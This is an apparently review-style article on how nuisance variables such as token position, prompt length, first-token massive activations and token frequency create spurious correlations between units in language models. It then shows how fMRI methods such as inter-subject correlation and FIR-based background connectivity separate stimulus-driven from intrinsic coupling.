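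These heads had the largest effect on the right answer, so it would be a mistake to treat them as noise. Opiełka and colleagues also selected heads that represent a relation similarly in every format. When used for steering, these heads had smaller effects within one format but more consistent effects across formats. The top five heads of the two kinds did not overlap in any of the four models.

For models trained for conversation, software also wraps each message in special markers that show whose turn it is. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version using a *crosscoder*, a relative of the SAE that describes two models with one shared set of features. About 40% of the features specific to the chat version were active mainly on the markers. That figure covers only features that appear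 to be new in the chat version, so the share among all features is probably much lower. Features that fire on the same marker will correlate over tokens, and also over prompts if the researcher mixes chat prompts with plain text.

### Position in the text

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured how much of a model's internal activity depends on position alone. They ran many texts of equal length through a model and split the vector h(c, t), for text c at position t, into four parts:

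h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

The first part, μ, is the average over all texts and positions. The positional part, pos(t), is the average at position t over all texts, minus μ. The context part, ctx(c), is the average of text c over all its positions, minus μ. The residual contains everything else, including information about the particular token.

The positional part was large in GPT-2. On web text, its size relative to that of the vectors (after subtracting μ) averaged 0.84 across layers, compared with 0.30 in BLOOM and 0.14 in Llama 2. These ratios compare the strongest direction of the positional part with the strongest direction of the vectors, so they are not shares of variance. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token at the input, while the other two models encode position within attention, which may explain some of the difference. The ratio also depends on the layer,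 and in GPT-2 it was still 0.98 in layer 7 but only 0.08 after the last layer.

The positional part of the vector changes smoothly along the text and occupies few dimensions, about 11 of GPT-2's 768. In BLOOM, a similar pattern appeared even when the text was random tokens. If two units respond to this part, their activity can rise and fall together along every prompt, whatever its topic.

SAE features can also track position. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. They took 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and correlated the activity along each feature's direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. For each distance, they found features that tracked it. Features that tracked position within a sentence or paragraph were prominent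 before layer 10, while those that tracked position in the whole text appeared throughout the model. Artificially added line breaks did not disrupt the paragraph features' tracking, so these features seem to follow real paragraph structure.

These dense features reflect something in the model, not a by-product of SAE training. When Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the directions of the dense features and trained a new SAE on what remained, it learned almost no dense features. Many of the original dense features came in pairs that point in opposite directions, so both features in a pair describe a single quantity. A researcher could mistake the negative correlation between them for inhibition.

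A filter like the one Deng and colleagues used, which drops features active on more than 1% of tokens, would remove the dense position features. Studies of attention heads or raw activations usually have no such filter. The filter also doesn't help if position affects how strongly a rare feature fires.

### Prompt length

At the last token of a prompt, position equals prompt length. Features that track position therefore also track length at that token, and they will correlate with each other across prompts of different lengths.

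The problem remains when researchers measure the whole prompt. Suppose two units vary independently from token to token, following a normal distribution. A researcher records the highest activation of each unit on every prompt. Longer prompts offer more chances for a high value, so the expected maximum is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for 10 tokens and 2.51 for 100. If half the prompts have 10 tokens and half have 100, the recorded values correlate at about 0.47, even though the units are independent.

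Averaging over tokens creates a different bias. A feature that fires exactly once per prompt, always with the same strength, has a lower average in longer prompts. The averages of two such features correlate perfectly across prompts of different lengths, even if the features fire on different tokens.

### The first token

In many models, a few numbers in the first token's residual-stream vector become extremely large after an early layer and stay large until near the final layer. Researchers call these *massive activations*. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. At least 98% of tokens produced massive activations when placed first, but they rarely did so in later positions.

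The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention layer applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt. This turns its vector towards a direction that an early MLP amplifies strongly. Full stops and line breaks can be amplified similarly, because some early heads make them attend mostly to themselves. A seemingly trivial delimiter can therefore change the model's activity considerably.

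In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this explanation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues assume that the MLP's activation function leaves its input almost unchanged for these tokens, but Mao and colleagues found this to be approximately true in only one of six models. They trace massive activations to a single number in the MLP's input. In Llama 3.2 1B, this number was 8.8 for the first token of a random sequence and about 1 or less for the others. When they fed random numbers into the MLP, massive activations appeared if the largest number was in that position, but not if it was in the other positions they tried. In both explanations, the token's meaning hardly matters. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise reports that after one layer the first token's vector points in almost the same direction whatever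 the input.

The affected numbers rise together and keep nearly fixed ratios to one another, so they can correlate almost perfectly across tokens. The pooling formula gives a correlation of 0.91 for two units that are 100 standard deviations above their usual level on one token in 1,000 and otherwise unrelated. This could partly explain why Zheng and colleagues found many of the same highly correlated "hubs" in every text, if their correlations included the first token.

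Massive activations often occur together with *attention sinks*, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The sink is usually the first token. Two heads could correlate because both attend to it whenever they have little to contribute. Suppressing massive activations might not remove this shared behaviour. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with an additional normalisation step, its largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of attention sinks fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%.

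Researchers often leave the first token out of their analyses, as Song and Zhong did. This removes its massive activations from a correlation over tokens, but not its effect on later tokens that attend to it. Massive activations on delimiters also remain, and these may have inflated the total against which Song and Zhong measured position in Llama 2. The first token may also carry useful information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites research that treats the sink as a way for a head to do nothing, but also a recent analysis arguing that the sink encodes global information that affects the model's output.

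### Token frequency

The evidence that token frequency creates correlations is less direct. Training updates a token's initial vector mostly when the token occurs, so the vectors of very rare tokens may remain close to their starting values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that a few tokens did not produce massive activations in first position, and most of these were rare characters from scripts with little training data. These tokens included some whose vectors had stayed close to their starting values. Units that respond to the difference between such vectors and those of common tokens would correlate across a set of common and rare tokens.

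Word frequency also correlates with word class, since the most common words include function words such as "the", "of" and "in". In the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found dense features that distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words fairly well. Such features could correlate across tokens simply because sentences alternate between these two kinds of word.

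How often a feature is active also matters. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features of Gemma 2 9B to match equivalent items, such as terms from two databases. Features active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text accounted for 56–91% of the cosine similarity between correctly matched items. Giving rare features more weight reduced the frequent features' share to 0–6%. The result is about similarity between texts, not correlation between units, but it suggests that features with little specific content can dominate an unweighted comparison.

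### What a fixed template removes

The simplest precaution is to use one template for every prompt and change only the item, such as the country. The table shows which nuisance variables can still create a correlation between units.

| Nuisance | Over prompts | Over tokens of one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Template wording, delimiters and chat markers | No | Yes |
| Answer format | No | Yes, through the tokens that express it |
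| First token | No, if it is always the same | Yes |
| Token position | Yes, after items of different lengths | Yes |
| Prompt length | Yes, if items differ in length | No |
| Token frequency | Yes | Yes |

Position and length still vary within a single template because items differ in their number of tokens. In "The capital of X is", the country always starts in the same place, but a longer name moves "is" further along. If half the names have one token and half have three, and two units each shift by one standard deviation between the groups, the pooling formula gives a correlation of 0.2. The positional part of the vector changes smoothly, so a difference of one or two tokens may well have a smaller effect. The problem is likely to be greater when the items are film reviews or news articles.

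Frequency is harder to control for because it is tied to both length and content. Tokenisers tend to split rare names into more pieces, so a set of prompts that includes Kiribati as well as France will usually vary in both frequency and length. Choosing only names with one token would equalise length, but some would still be much more common than others. Models also tend to answer less accurately about places that their training data rarely mentions. A correlation that follows frequency may therefore partly reflect how well the model answers the question.

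A fixed template can also introduce its own variation. In a multiple-choice template, the letter of the right answer changes from prompt to prompt, so units that respond to the letter "B" will correlate even if they have no role in finding the capital. The results of Opiełka and colleagues suggest that a group of heads found with one template may behave differently with another. A researcher can discover this only by changing the format.

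## How fMRI tests whether a correlation repeats with the stimulus

fMRI researchers can test whether a stimulus makes two brain regions correlate by presenting it twice with the same timing, either to one person or to two different people. They then correlate region A's activity during one presentation with region B's activity during the other. Head motion or a stray thought is unlikely to recur at the same second in both presentations, so any correlation that remains, called *stimulus-locked correlation*, should come from the stimulus.

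### Three parts of a signal

Simony, Honey and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic reconfiguration of the default mode network during narrative comprehension*, treat the signal from each small block of brain tissue as the sum of three parts. The stimulus-locked part, S, follows the stimulus and takes the same course every time. The intrinsic part, I, is neural activity that does not reliably follow the stimulus, such as daydreaming. The last part, N, is noise from outside the nervous system, including breathing, heartbeat and head motion. With a prime to mark region B and numbers for the presentations,

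A₁ = S + I₁ + N₁

B₂ = S′ + I′₂ + N′₂

S and S′ have no numbers because they are the same in both presentations.

The covariance of two signals is their correlation before division by the two standard deviations. If the three kinds of activity are unrelated to one another, the covariance between the regions within one presentation is

cov(A₁, B₁) = cov(S, S′) + cov(I₁, I′₁) + cov(N₁, N′₁)

Between presentations, it is

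cov(A₁, B₂) = cov(S, S′) + cov(I₁, I′₂) + cov(N₁, N′₂) = cov(S, S′)

The last two terms are zero because intrinsic activity and noise in the first presentation are unrelated to those in the second.

Suppose each region's signal has a variance of 10 during a story, with 2 from S, 5 from I and 3 from N, and that these components contribute 1, 3 and 2 respectively to the covariance between the regions. The correlation within one presentation is (1 + 3 + 2)/10 = 0.6, and the correlation between presentations is 1/10 = 0.1. If the researcher switches the story off, the variance falls to 8, the correlation within a presentation becomes 5/8, or about 0.63, and the correlation between presentations falls to 0. Ordinary connectivity barely changes in this example because most of the covariance comes from I and N.

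The correlation of 0.1 understates how closely the stimulus-locked parts follow each other, since on their own they correlate at 1/2 = 0.5. Comparing presentations removes I and N from the covariance but leaves them in the variances, which make up the denominator of the correlation. One remedy is to correlate region A in one listener with the average of region B in 17 others. Averaging cancels most of the intrinsic activity and noise in region B, and the correlation rises to about 0.2. *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation* (Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example for a single region, where averaging raises the correlation from about 0.5 to 0.71. Another remedy is to divide by how well each region correlates with itself between presentations. Here that correlation is 0.2 for both regions, so the result is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

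### A story in order and out of order

Simony and colleagues used this approach to study the default mode network, which includes the posterior cingulate cortex and the medial prefrontal cortex. Researchers have traditionally linked this network to mind-wandering and other thought unrelated to the outside world. Its ordinary connectivity looks much the same with or without a stimulus, so it was unclear whether the network processes outside information.

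The researchers scanned four groups of people. One group heard an intact seven-minute story recorded at a live storytelling event. Another heard the story's 11 paragraphs in scrambled order, and a third heard its 608 words in scrambled order. The fourth group rested with their eyes open and heard nothing. The main comparisons used 18 people per condition.

For each pair of regions, Simony and colleagues correlated the first region's activity in one listener with the second region's average activity in all the other listeners in that condition. They repeated this for every listener and averaged the results. They call the measure *inter-subject functional correlation* (ISFC). Ordinary functional connectivity instead correlates the two regions' activity within the same listener.

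Ordinary connectivity with the posterior cingulate cortex identified the same network in all four conditions. ISFC showed no significant correlations in the network at rest or when the words were scrambled. It showed the network when the paragraphs were scrambled, and most strongly for the intact story. The word-scrambled recording contained the same words as the story, so the sound and meaning of individual words can't explain the difference. *Widespread correlation patterns of fMRI signal across visual cortex reflect eccentricity organization* (2015) reports that ordinary connectivity is similarly stable in the visual system. The spatial pattern of correlations between visual areas was similar at rest and during a film, and the two patterns had an average correlation of 0.84 within a hemisphere and 0.71 between hemispheres.

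Simony and colleagues then trained a classifier to identify a person's condition from the correlations among ten regions of the network. It was right 37% of the time with ordinary connectivity and 80% with ISFC, compared with 25% for guessing. When the classifier received only the average of all the correlations, it was right 35% of the time with ordinary connectivity and 40% with ISFC. Most of the useful information was therefore in which regions correlated, rather than in how strongly the network correlated overall.

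The pattern of correlations also replicated. ISFC patterns from two separate groups of 18 listeners correlated at 0.88 for the intact story, compared with 0.01 for two groups at rest. The patterns also changed as the story went on. When Simony and colleagues divided it into 14 segments of 30 seconds, a classifier could identify the segment 42% of the time from ISFC but only 13% from ordinary connectivity, with chance at about 7%. Some of this advantage may come from averaging, because ISFC draws on the average signal of many people while ordinary connectivity compares two noisy signals from one person. But averaging can't create a replicable pattern without a shared signal, as the near-zero correlation at rest shows.

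ISFC can be negative as well as positive. The average correlation between part of the default mode network and language areas varied between about 0.4 and −0.22 during the story, and a second group of listeners showed similar changes. The positive and negative periods would partly cancel in a single correlation over the whole seven-minute story, hiding much of the relationship.

The method assumes that noise is unrelated between people. To check this, Simony and colleagues recorded breathing and heart rate in nine more people, both at rest and during the story. They found traces of these noise sources in ordinary connectivity but not in ISFC.

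### Separate trials in the same visual system

A researcher can make the same comparison between trials instead of people. Henriksson, Khaligh-Razavi and colleagues (2015) did this in *Visual representations are dominated by intrinsic fluctuations correlated between areas* to find out whether different visual areas represent natural images in the same way. For each area, they made a table of how much the activity pattern differed between every pair of images. If two areas have similar tables, images that produce similar patterns in one area also do so in the other.

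The tables for two areas were very similar when they came from the same trials, but quite distinct when they came from separate trials. Henriksson and colleagues attribute the extra similarity to fluctuations in the average activity of whole areas, which rose and fell together across the visual cortex. If activity happened to be high everywhere while one image was on the screen, that image would look unusual in every area, even if the areas responded to its content in different ways.

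The comparison between separate trials also made the areas easier to tell apart. In the early visual areas V1 to V3, the dissimilarities fitted a model based on filters for edges and textures of different sizes and orientations. In the lateral occipital cortex, which responds to objects, the dissimilarities fitted a simple division between animate and inanimate things. A researcher using only the same-trial tables could have concluded that these areas represent much the same information.

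The fluctuations also made trials close together in time look alike. Henriksson and colleagues found, in a further analysis of three people who saw 140 images in each of 25 runs, that the difference between two patterns depended on the time between the trials. Two images shown one after the other could therefore appear related only because of when they were shown.

### Signal and noise correlation in single neurons

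Researchers who record from individual neurons have long made the same distinction. They present each stimulus many times and count how often each neuron fires on each trial. Pernice and Azeredo da Silveira (2018), in *Interpretation of correlated neural variability from models of feed-forward and recurrent circuits*, give the usual definitions. Write r₁(s, T) and r₂(s, T) for the responses of two neurons on trial T of stimulus s, and r̄₁(s) and r̄₂(s) for their averages over trials. Then

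signal correlation = correlation over stimuli between r̄₁(s) and r̄₂(s)

noise correlation = correlation over trials between r₁(s, T) and r₂(s, T), averaged over stimuli

For example, two neurons might both fire on average 4 times for a low tone, 8 times for a middle tone and 12 times for a high tone. Their signal correlation is 1, however much their firing varies between trials. They also have a positive noise correlation if both tend to fire more than usual on the same low-tone trials.

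Researchers shuffle the trials to isolate what the stimulus contributes. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis* (Magri, Whittingstall and colleagues, 2009) describes the procedure. For each stimulus, the researcher randomly reorders the trials separately for each neuron, so the first neuron's response on trial 3 might be paired with the second neuron's response on trial 11. Each neuron keeps the same set of responses to each stimulus, but the new pairs no longer reflect anything the two neurons shared on a particular trial. Researchers call the remaining correlation the *shuffle predictor* because it predicts how much correlation the stimulus would produce by itself.

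The shuffle predictor pairs one neuron's response to a stimulus with another neuron's response to a different presentation of it, just as ISFC does with brain regions. Researchers studying how neurons are connected usually subtract the shuffle predictor and keep the noise correlation, whereas researchers using ISFC keep the stimulus-locked part and discard the rest. Background connectivity is the fMRI counterpart of subtracting the shuffle predictor. Magri and colleagues warn that the word "noise" can mislead, because noise correlations can reflect interesting neural effects.

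### Coupling that the method discards

ISFC can miss even a direct connection. Suppose that region A drives region B but that A's activity is unrelated to the stimulus. The regions correlate strongly within each presentation but not between presentations, because A's activity during the first is unrelated to B's activity during the second. So the absence of ISFC at rest can't show that the regions of the default mode network were disconnected, and their anatomical connections do persist when nobody is listening to a story.

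The discarded part can contain evidence about those connections. Pernice and Azeredo da Silveira compared three possible sources of noise correlation: connections among the recorded neurons, shared input from elsewhere, and a shared gain that scales all the neurons' responses together. Each source predicts a different relationship between the neurons' firing rates and how much they vary together. For example, shared gain makes the covariance of two neurons proportional to the product of their firing rates. They tested these predictions on recordings from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised mice that heard 65 sounds 15 times each. A model with connections among the neurons reproduced the observed pattern, which shuffling the trials would have destroyed.

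ISFC also misses responses that follow the stimulus but differ from person to person. For example, a story may remind only one listener of a childhood holiday. Nastase and colleagues include such responses as a separate term in their version of the model, and correlating activity between people removes this term along with the noise.

Simony et al. and Nastase et al. both suggest that presenting the stimulus to the same person again can recover some of these responses. But a person who already knows how a story ends won't hear it the same way the second time. Nastase et al. also point out that responses weaken with repetition, and that some personal responses vary in timing, so they would not line up even within one person.

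### Common input from the stimulus

Region A in one listener's brain can't influence region B in another's, so any correlation between them has to come from the story both people heard. This correlation, the ISFC, can be the same whether the story drives A and A drives B in every listener, or the story drives A and B separately.

Nastase and colleagues say ISFC is meant to measure "systematic stimulus-evoked communication across brain regions". The calculation can't establish that two regions communicate, because the stimulus may be a common input to both.

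Experiments can narrow down which property of the stimulus the regions follow. Simony and colleagues rearranged the responses to the scrambled paragraphs into the story's original order and compared them with the responses to the intact story. In the auditory network, the strength of ISFC during a paragraph was similar whichever paragraphs had come before it. In the default mode network, it depended on the preceding paragraphs, so these regions seem to follow something that builds up over several paragraphs, such as the plot. Common input from the sound of the current paragraph therefore can't fully explain their correlation, but several regions could still be following the plot independently.

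Simony and colleagues also had 30 other people listen to the story and then fill in 40 gaps in a transcript. They better remembered the parts of the story with stronger ISFC (r = 0.6). Stronger coupling between regions might help memory, but an exciting passage could also increase both ISFC and recall without one affecting the other.

### Nuisances that repeat

Repeating a stimulus removes noise from the correlation only if the noise differs between presentations. In the invented example above, noise contributed a covariance of 2 within each presentation and none between presentations. If instead a tense scene made every listener hold their breath, and half of this covariance recurred as a result, the correlation between presentations would double from 0.1 to 0.2. The researcher would then attribute all of it to neural responses to the story.

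Some nuisances recur because they are part of the experiment's design. If a scan alternates between rest and a task, activity in many brain regions rises at the start of each task period and falls at the end. Nastase and colleagues warn that these changes can dominate a correlation between different people's brain activity. They recommend dropping at least the first 10 seconds of each period, though the changes may last much longer. A prompt template is also a nuisance of this kind, because it recurs word for word whenever the researcher repeats the prompt.

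The order of events in a task can also create false similarity, as Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) found in *Representational structure or task structure?* They examined how similar a region's activity patterns were across task conditions. This differs from the correlation between regions but is vulnerable to the same kind of error. In the experiment they analysed, people made judgements about overlapping pictures of faces and houses. The task had 16 conditions, and the rules determined which could follow which.

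Cai and colleagues ran the same analysis on brain data and on random numbers, and obtained almost the same groups of task conditions from both. The brain data came from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. Its patterns for the 16 conditions fell into groups that matched the structure of the task, as if the region represented that structure. The similarities computed from random numbers explained 84% of the variance in those computed from the real data, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

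The false similarity arises because the BOLD response to an event typically lasts more than 12 seconds, so the responses to successive events overlap. Researchers use regression to separate them, and write the measured signals as Y = Xβ + ε. Here X contains the expected time course of the response to each condition, β the unknown patterns of activity and ε the noise. The estimated patterns are

β̂ = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

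The second term is the error. When two conditions often occur close together, their expected time courses overlap and the regression can't separate them cleanly, so the errors in their estimated patterns are correlated. The estimated patterns can then look related even if the true patterns are unrelated or there is no true pattern.

Skipping the regression does not solve the problem, because fMRI noise changes slowly and measurements a few seconds apart tend to be similar. Cai and colleagues analyzed scans of people at rest as if the people had been doing the task. They compared the raw activity recorded six seconds after each imaginary event and again found a false structure. The order of the events and the slowness of the noise together explained 51% of its variance (with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points).

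Comparing patterns from separate scanner runs removes much of this error. The noise in one run is independent of the noise in another, so on average it adds nothing to the covariance between their patterns. The correlation still comes out too low because noise inflates the variances in the denominator. In Cai and colleagues' simulations with weak signals, two different conditions could appear more similar to each other than one condition did to itself in another run.

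Averaging repeated runs does not remove the bias if a researcher computes similarities within each run and uses the same order of events every time, because the same bias appears in every run. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend using different orders for different runs and participants wherever the task permits.

A fixed order can also bias a comparison between separate runs if the researcher uses raw activity, because the real responses overlap, as well as the noise. Suppose the true patterns for conditions P and Q are unrelated and equally strong, but Q always follows P, and every measurement of P also contains half of Q's pattern. Even without noise, the measured pattern for P in one run will correlate with the pattern for Q in another at 0.5/√1.25, or about 0.45. Varying the order would spread this overlap across many pairs of conditions.

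Researchers can also change the form of the stimulus between presentations while keeping its content. Nastase and colleagues describe an experiment in which people heard or read the same narrative. Responses in early auditory and visual areas depended on the form, but some other areas responded similarly to both. Another experiment correlated the brain activity of Russian speakers who heard a story in Russian with that of English speakers who heard a translation. Both experiments compared each area with itself, but researchers can also correlate region A's activity during one version with region B's during the other. Sounds and word forms that appear in only one version can't produce this correlation, although the two regions may still be responding separately to the shared content.

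## How fMRI measures background connectivity

In fMRI, *background connectivity* is the correlation between activity in two brain regions that remains during a task after a researcher has removed the average response to the stimulus. Researchers who measure it usually treat it as real coupling that depends on what the person is doing. The method keeps intrinsic activity and removes stimulus-locked activity, whereas comparisons between presentations or people do the opposite.

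In the invented story example, the ordinary correlation between the two regions was 0.6. Removing the response to the story has the same effect in this example as switching the story off, so the background correlation is about 0.63. Removing the noise as well would leave a covariance of 3 and a variance of 5, so the correlation would be 0.6 again. The size of a correlation is therefore weak evidence of whether it comes from the stimulus, intrinsic activity or noise.

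### The procedure

In *Perception and memory retrieval states are reflected in distributed patterns of background functional connectivity*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether brain regions are coupled differently when a person examines a picture than when the picture prompts a memory. Their 24 participants first learned pairs of pictures, with a face and a scene in each pair. In the scanner they saw one picture at a time, in blocks of eight. In some blocks they judged the picture itself, for example whether a face was male or female. In others they made the same kind of judgement about the paired picture, which was not shown. A third condition repeated the first task with partly scrambled pictures, to make it about as hard as the memory task.

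The analysis began with *nuisance regression*, which removes signals that mostly reflect noise. The researchers used eight such signals: six measures of head motion, and the average signals from white matter and from the fluid in and around the brain. White matter consists mainly of nerve fibres, and the fluid contains no neurons, so fluctuations there probably come from the body or the scanner. For each voxel, the researchers found the weighted sum of the eight signals that best matched the voxel's own signal, then subtracted that sum from the voxel's signal.

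The next step estimates the average response to the task with a *finite impulse response* (FIR) model. Other models assume that the BOLD signal rises and falls in a standard shape after each event. An FIR model assumes no shape and has a separate unknown for every time point after the start of a block. Li, Wang and colleagues used 36 time points, one second apart, for two kinds of picture in three conditions, which makes 216 unknowns per voxel. When blocks don't overlap, the best estimate for a time point is simply the average of the signal at that time over all blocks of the same kind. (When they do, regression can separate the overlapping responses.) The researcher then subtracts this average. If yₖ(t) is the signal t seconds into block k, and ȳ(t) its average over blocks, the residual is

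eₖ(t) = yₖ(t) − ȳ(t)

Suppose region A's signal six seconds into each of four blocks is 5, 7, 6 and 6, and region B's is 2, 4, 2 and 4. Subtracting their averages, 6 and 3, leaves residuals of −1, 1, 0 and 0 for A and −1, 1, −1 and 1 for B, which correlate at about 0.71. Adding 50 to every reading in A would not change its residuals or the correlation.

Finally, the researcher correlates the residuals separately for each task. Li, Wang and colleagues did this for each block and every pair of 92,745 voxels, about 4.3 billion pairs.

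The subtraction also removes some of the background fluctuations. With R blocks, the average includes 1/R of each block's own fluctuations. If these fluctuations are independent from block to block, the subtraction multiplies both their variance and their covariance between regions by 1 − 1/R, so the factor cancels in the correlation. Li, Wang and colleagues had eight blocks of each kind, so about seven-eighths of the variance remained. With a single block, the average would equal the signal and every residual would be zero.

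A classifier could distinguish perception from remembering with high accuracy using the background correlations of people it had not been trained on. Regions of the control network, which helps direct attention and behaviour, were more strongly coupled during perception, while regions of the default mode network were more strongly coupled during remembering. The retrosplenial cortex switched its coupling from one network to the other. Li, Wang and colleagues interpret these patterns as sustained mental states. The scrambled pictures matched the memory task in accuracy but not in reaction time, so difficulty may still explain some of the difference. People may also breathe differently when they try to remember something, and a classifier could learn to detect the effect of this if most people do it.

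### Attention changes which areas are coupled

Background connectivity can change in a specific way when a person's goal changes, which is one reason to take it seriously. Al-Aidroos, Said and Turk-Browne (2012), in *Top-down attention switches coupling between low-level and high-level areas*, studied attention to faces or scenes. Some high-level visual areas respond mainly to faces and others mainly to scenes, and both depend on the same low-level areas. Previous research had suggested that attention works by changing how strongly visual areas respond to a stimulus.

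Al-Aidroos and colleagues found that attention also changes which areas fluctuate together. Low-level areas shared intrinsic activity only with the high-level areas relevant to the current goal. This change was independent of evoked activity and persisted without visual stimulation. It was a better predictor of how well people directed their attention than changes in the evoked response were.

A nuisance that affects the whole brain, such as breathing, would tend to strengthen both couplings together, so it can't easily explain a switch between them. Leftover responses to the pictures can't explain a switch that persists without pictures. But a common input could explain the switch, because some other part of the brain presumably keeps track of the goal, and its signals could drive low-level and high-level areas at the same time without either driving the other.

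Other research also finds that attention changes coupling. *Attention spotlight in V1-based cortico-cortical interactions in human visual hierarchy* reports background connectivity between V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and V4, a later one, in eight people. When participants focused on one spot instead of spreading their attention, V4 became more strongly coupled with the part of V1 that handles that spot and less strongly with other parts. The sample is small, but electrode recordings from neurons in macaques fit the result. *Top-down coordination of local cortical state during selective attention* reports that periods of vigorous and faint firing coincide across brain areas that represent the same part of the visual field. Attention strengthened this coordination, and the extent of the coordination predicted the animals' performance. Electrodes record neural firing directly, so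 changes in blood flow can't produce this coordination the way they can produce correlations in fMRI.

### How an evoked response inflates connectivity

Many researchers measure connectivity during a task without removing the average response. If a picture and a sound always appear together, visual and auditory areas will be active together, whether or not they interact. *Task activations produce spurious but systematic inflation of task functional connectivity estimates* (Cole, Ito and colleagues, 2019) tested how much this affects connectivity estimates.

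Cole and colleagues generated two random series with a correlation of −0.10, then raised both during two "task" blocks, which increased the correlation over the whole series to 0.79. (They describe the rise as one standard deviation, but by the pooling formula given earlier, an increase this large requires a rise of about four.) Within the blocks alone the correlation was −0.07, so a researcher with direct neural recordings could largely avoid the problem by ignoring the rest periods. This doesn't work for fMRI, because both signals climb slowly after a block starts. When Cole and colleagues smoothed the same series over time to imitate the BOLD response, the correlation rose to 0.95 and remained inflated within the blocks. Subtracting each series' average response reduced the correlation to −0.04.

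Their second simulation had 300 brain regions, of which 100 had no connection to the other 200. They stimulated 25 regions in the isolated group and 25 elsewhere during six long blocks in each of 24 simulated people. They then tested every pair of regions for a difference in connectivity between task and rest, at a threshold that should give false positives 1% of the time. The rate was 42.6% for pairs linking the isolated group to the rest of the network, where any difference had to be false. It was 2.0% without the simulated BOLD response.

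Cole and colleagues also analysed real scans of 75 people who performed seven tasks. They compared 360 regions, which make 64,620 pairs. The table shows how the results depended on the method used to remove the average response. The last column compares two versions of a memory task, in which people had to recognise either a fixed target or an item they had seen two steps earlier.

| How the researchers removed the average response | False positives between unconnected regions (simulation) | Pairs more strongly correlated during tasks than at rest (real scans) | Pairs that differed between two memory tasks (real scans) |
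|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 42.6% | 7.2% | 28.1% |
| One standard response shape | 20.3% | 4.9% | 25.0% |
| A flexible mix of plausible shapes | 1.1% | 3.0% | 12.9% |
| FIR model | 0.9% | 2.5% | 2.9% |

The standard shape doesn't fit every BOLD response because the response differs between people and regions. The part it doesn't fit stays in the residuals and still follows the timing of the task. Cole and colleagues therefore recommend the FIR model.

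Evoked responses can also lower a correlation. In the memory task, visual regions became more active and default mode network regions became less active. These opposite responses reduced the correlation between the regions, so connectivity looked too low until FIR regression removed the responses. Across the seven tasks, 10.9% to 49.8% of pairs had significantly higher correlations without FIR regression than with it, and 3.6% to 25.0% had significantly lower ones.

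Cole and colleagues found similar inflation in *psychophysiological interaction* (PPI), a common alternative to the Pearson correlation. PPI measures how much region B's signal changes per unit change in region A's, and tests whether this slope differs between conditions. The slope is the covariance of the two signals divided by the variance of A. When two otherwise unrelated regions have equal variances and the same evoked response, the response adds as much to the slope as to the correlation. PPI models usually also include the task, but they assume the standard response shape.

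The FIR model could remove real effects along with the evoked response. This was not a problem in the simulation, where it missed 13.7% of the effects present in the simulated neural activity, slightly fewer than the 14.5% missed with no correction. The real scans are harder to judge because nobody knows which connections truly change. The FIR model and the flexible mix of shapes performed almost equally well in the simulation, but when the memory tasks were compared, the FIR model found differences in 2.9% of pairs and the flexible mix found them in 12.9%. Cole and colleagues think the FIR model probably removed more of the evoked response, but they acknowledge that it may also have removed some real covariance.

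In the real scans, the average responses accounted for only about 10% of the variance that regions shared. But with tens of thousands of pairs of regions to test, even a small distortion can produce thousands of false differences.

### What remains in the residuals

An FIR model removes only activity that recurs at the same time after each event and with the same strength. It doesn't remove the effects of head motion at irregular moments, and nuisance regression may not remove them completely. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports a study in which 39 of 45 traits, including cognitive abilities and body mass index, still correlated with head motion after the researchers had corrected the scans for it. If people with a certain trait move more, the motion alone may make their connectivity look different.

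Breathing and heart rate also affect blood flow throughout the brain. The resulting signal, the *systemic low-frequency oscillation*, rises and falls over roughly 7 to 110 seconds. According to *Physiological arousal as a predominant source of individual differences in functional brain networks*, researchers can measure it even at a fingertip, and it differs across the body mainly in timing, because blood reaches different parts at different times. fMRI researchers can't simply filter it out because its frequencies overlap with those of the neural fluctuations they study.

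This blood-flow signal grows during a scan. *Brain-wide functional connectivity artifactually inflates throughout functional magnetic resonance imaging scans* (2024) reports that this growth increases apparent connectivity in both rest and task scans, at different rates in different regions. It also reports that standard ways of removing noise don't prevent the increase. Suppose two regions have unrelated activity, each with a variance of 1, and share a blood-flow signal with a variance of 0.25. Their correlation is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. If the variance of the shared signal doubles to 0.5, the correlation rises to 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33, even though neural activity hasn't changed. In an experiment that always put the memory task last, remembering would therefore seem to strengthen connectivity. Li, Wang and colleagues varied the order of their conditions between people, which should prevent this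 error in a group comparison.

The 2024 study used a method named RIPTiDe, which eliminated the false increases, according to McLean Hospital's *Researchers Discover a Significant Problem in Brain Imaging, Identify Fix*. *An evaluation of the efficacy of single-echo and multi-echo fMRI denoising strategies* describes how the software extracts slow fluctuations from the average grey matter signal and shifts them by up to 10 seconds in either direction to find the best match for each voxel. The software then subtracts the matched version from that voxel's signal, so the correction accounts for when blood reaches the voxel.

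The blood-flow signal also varies with how alert a person is. *A non-neuronal fMRI signal* cites an experiment in which the stimulant methylphenidate weakened the signal and people also reacted faster. A task that makes people more alert could therefore change their apparent connectivity through blood flow. A researcher interested in alertness might not want to remove the signal.

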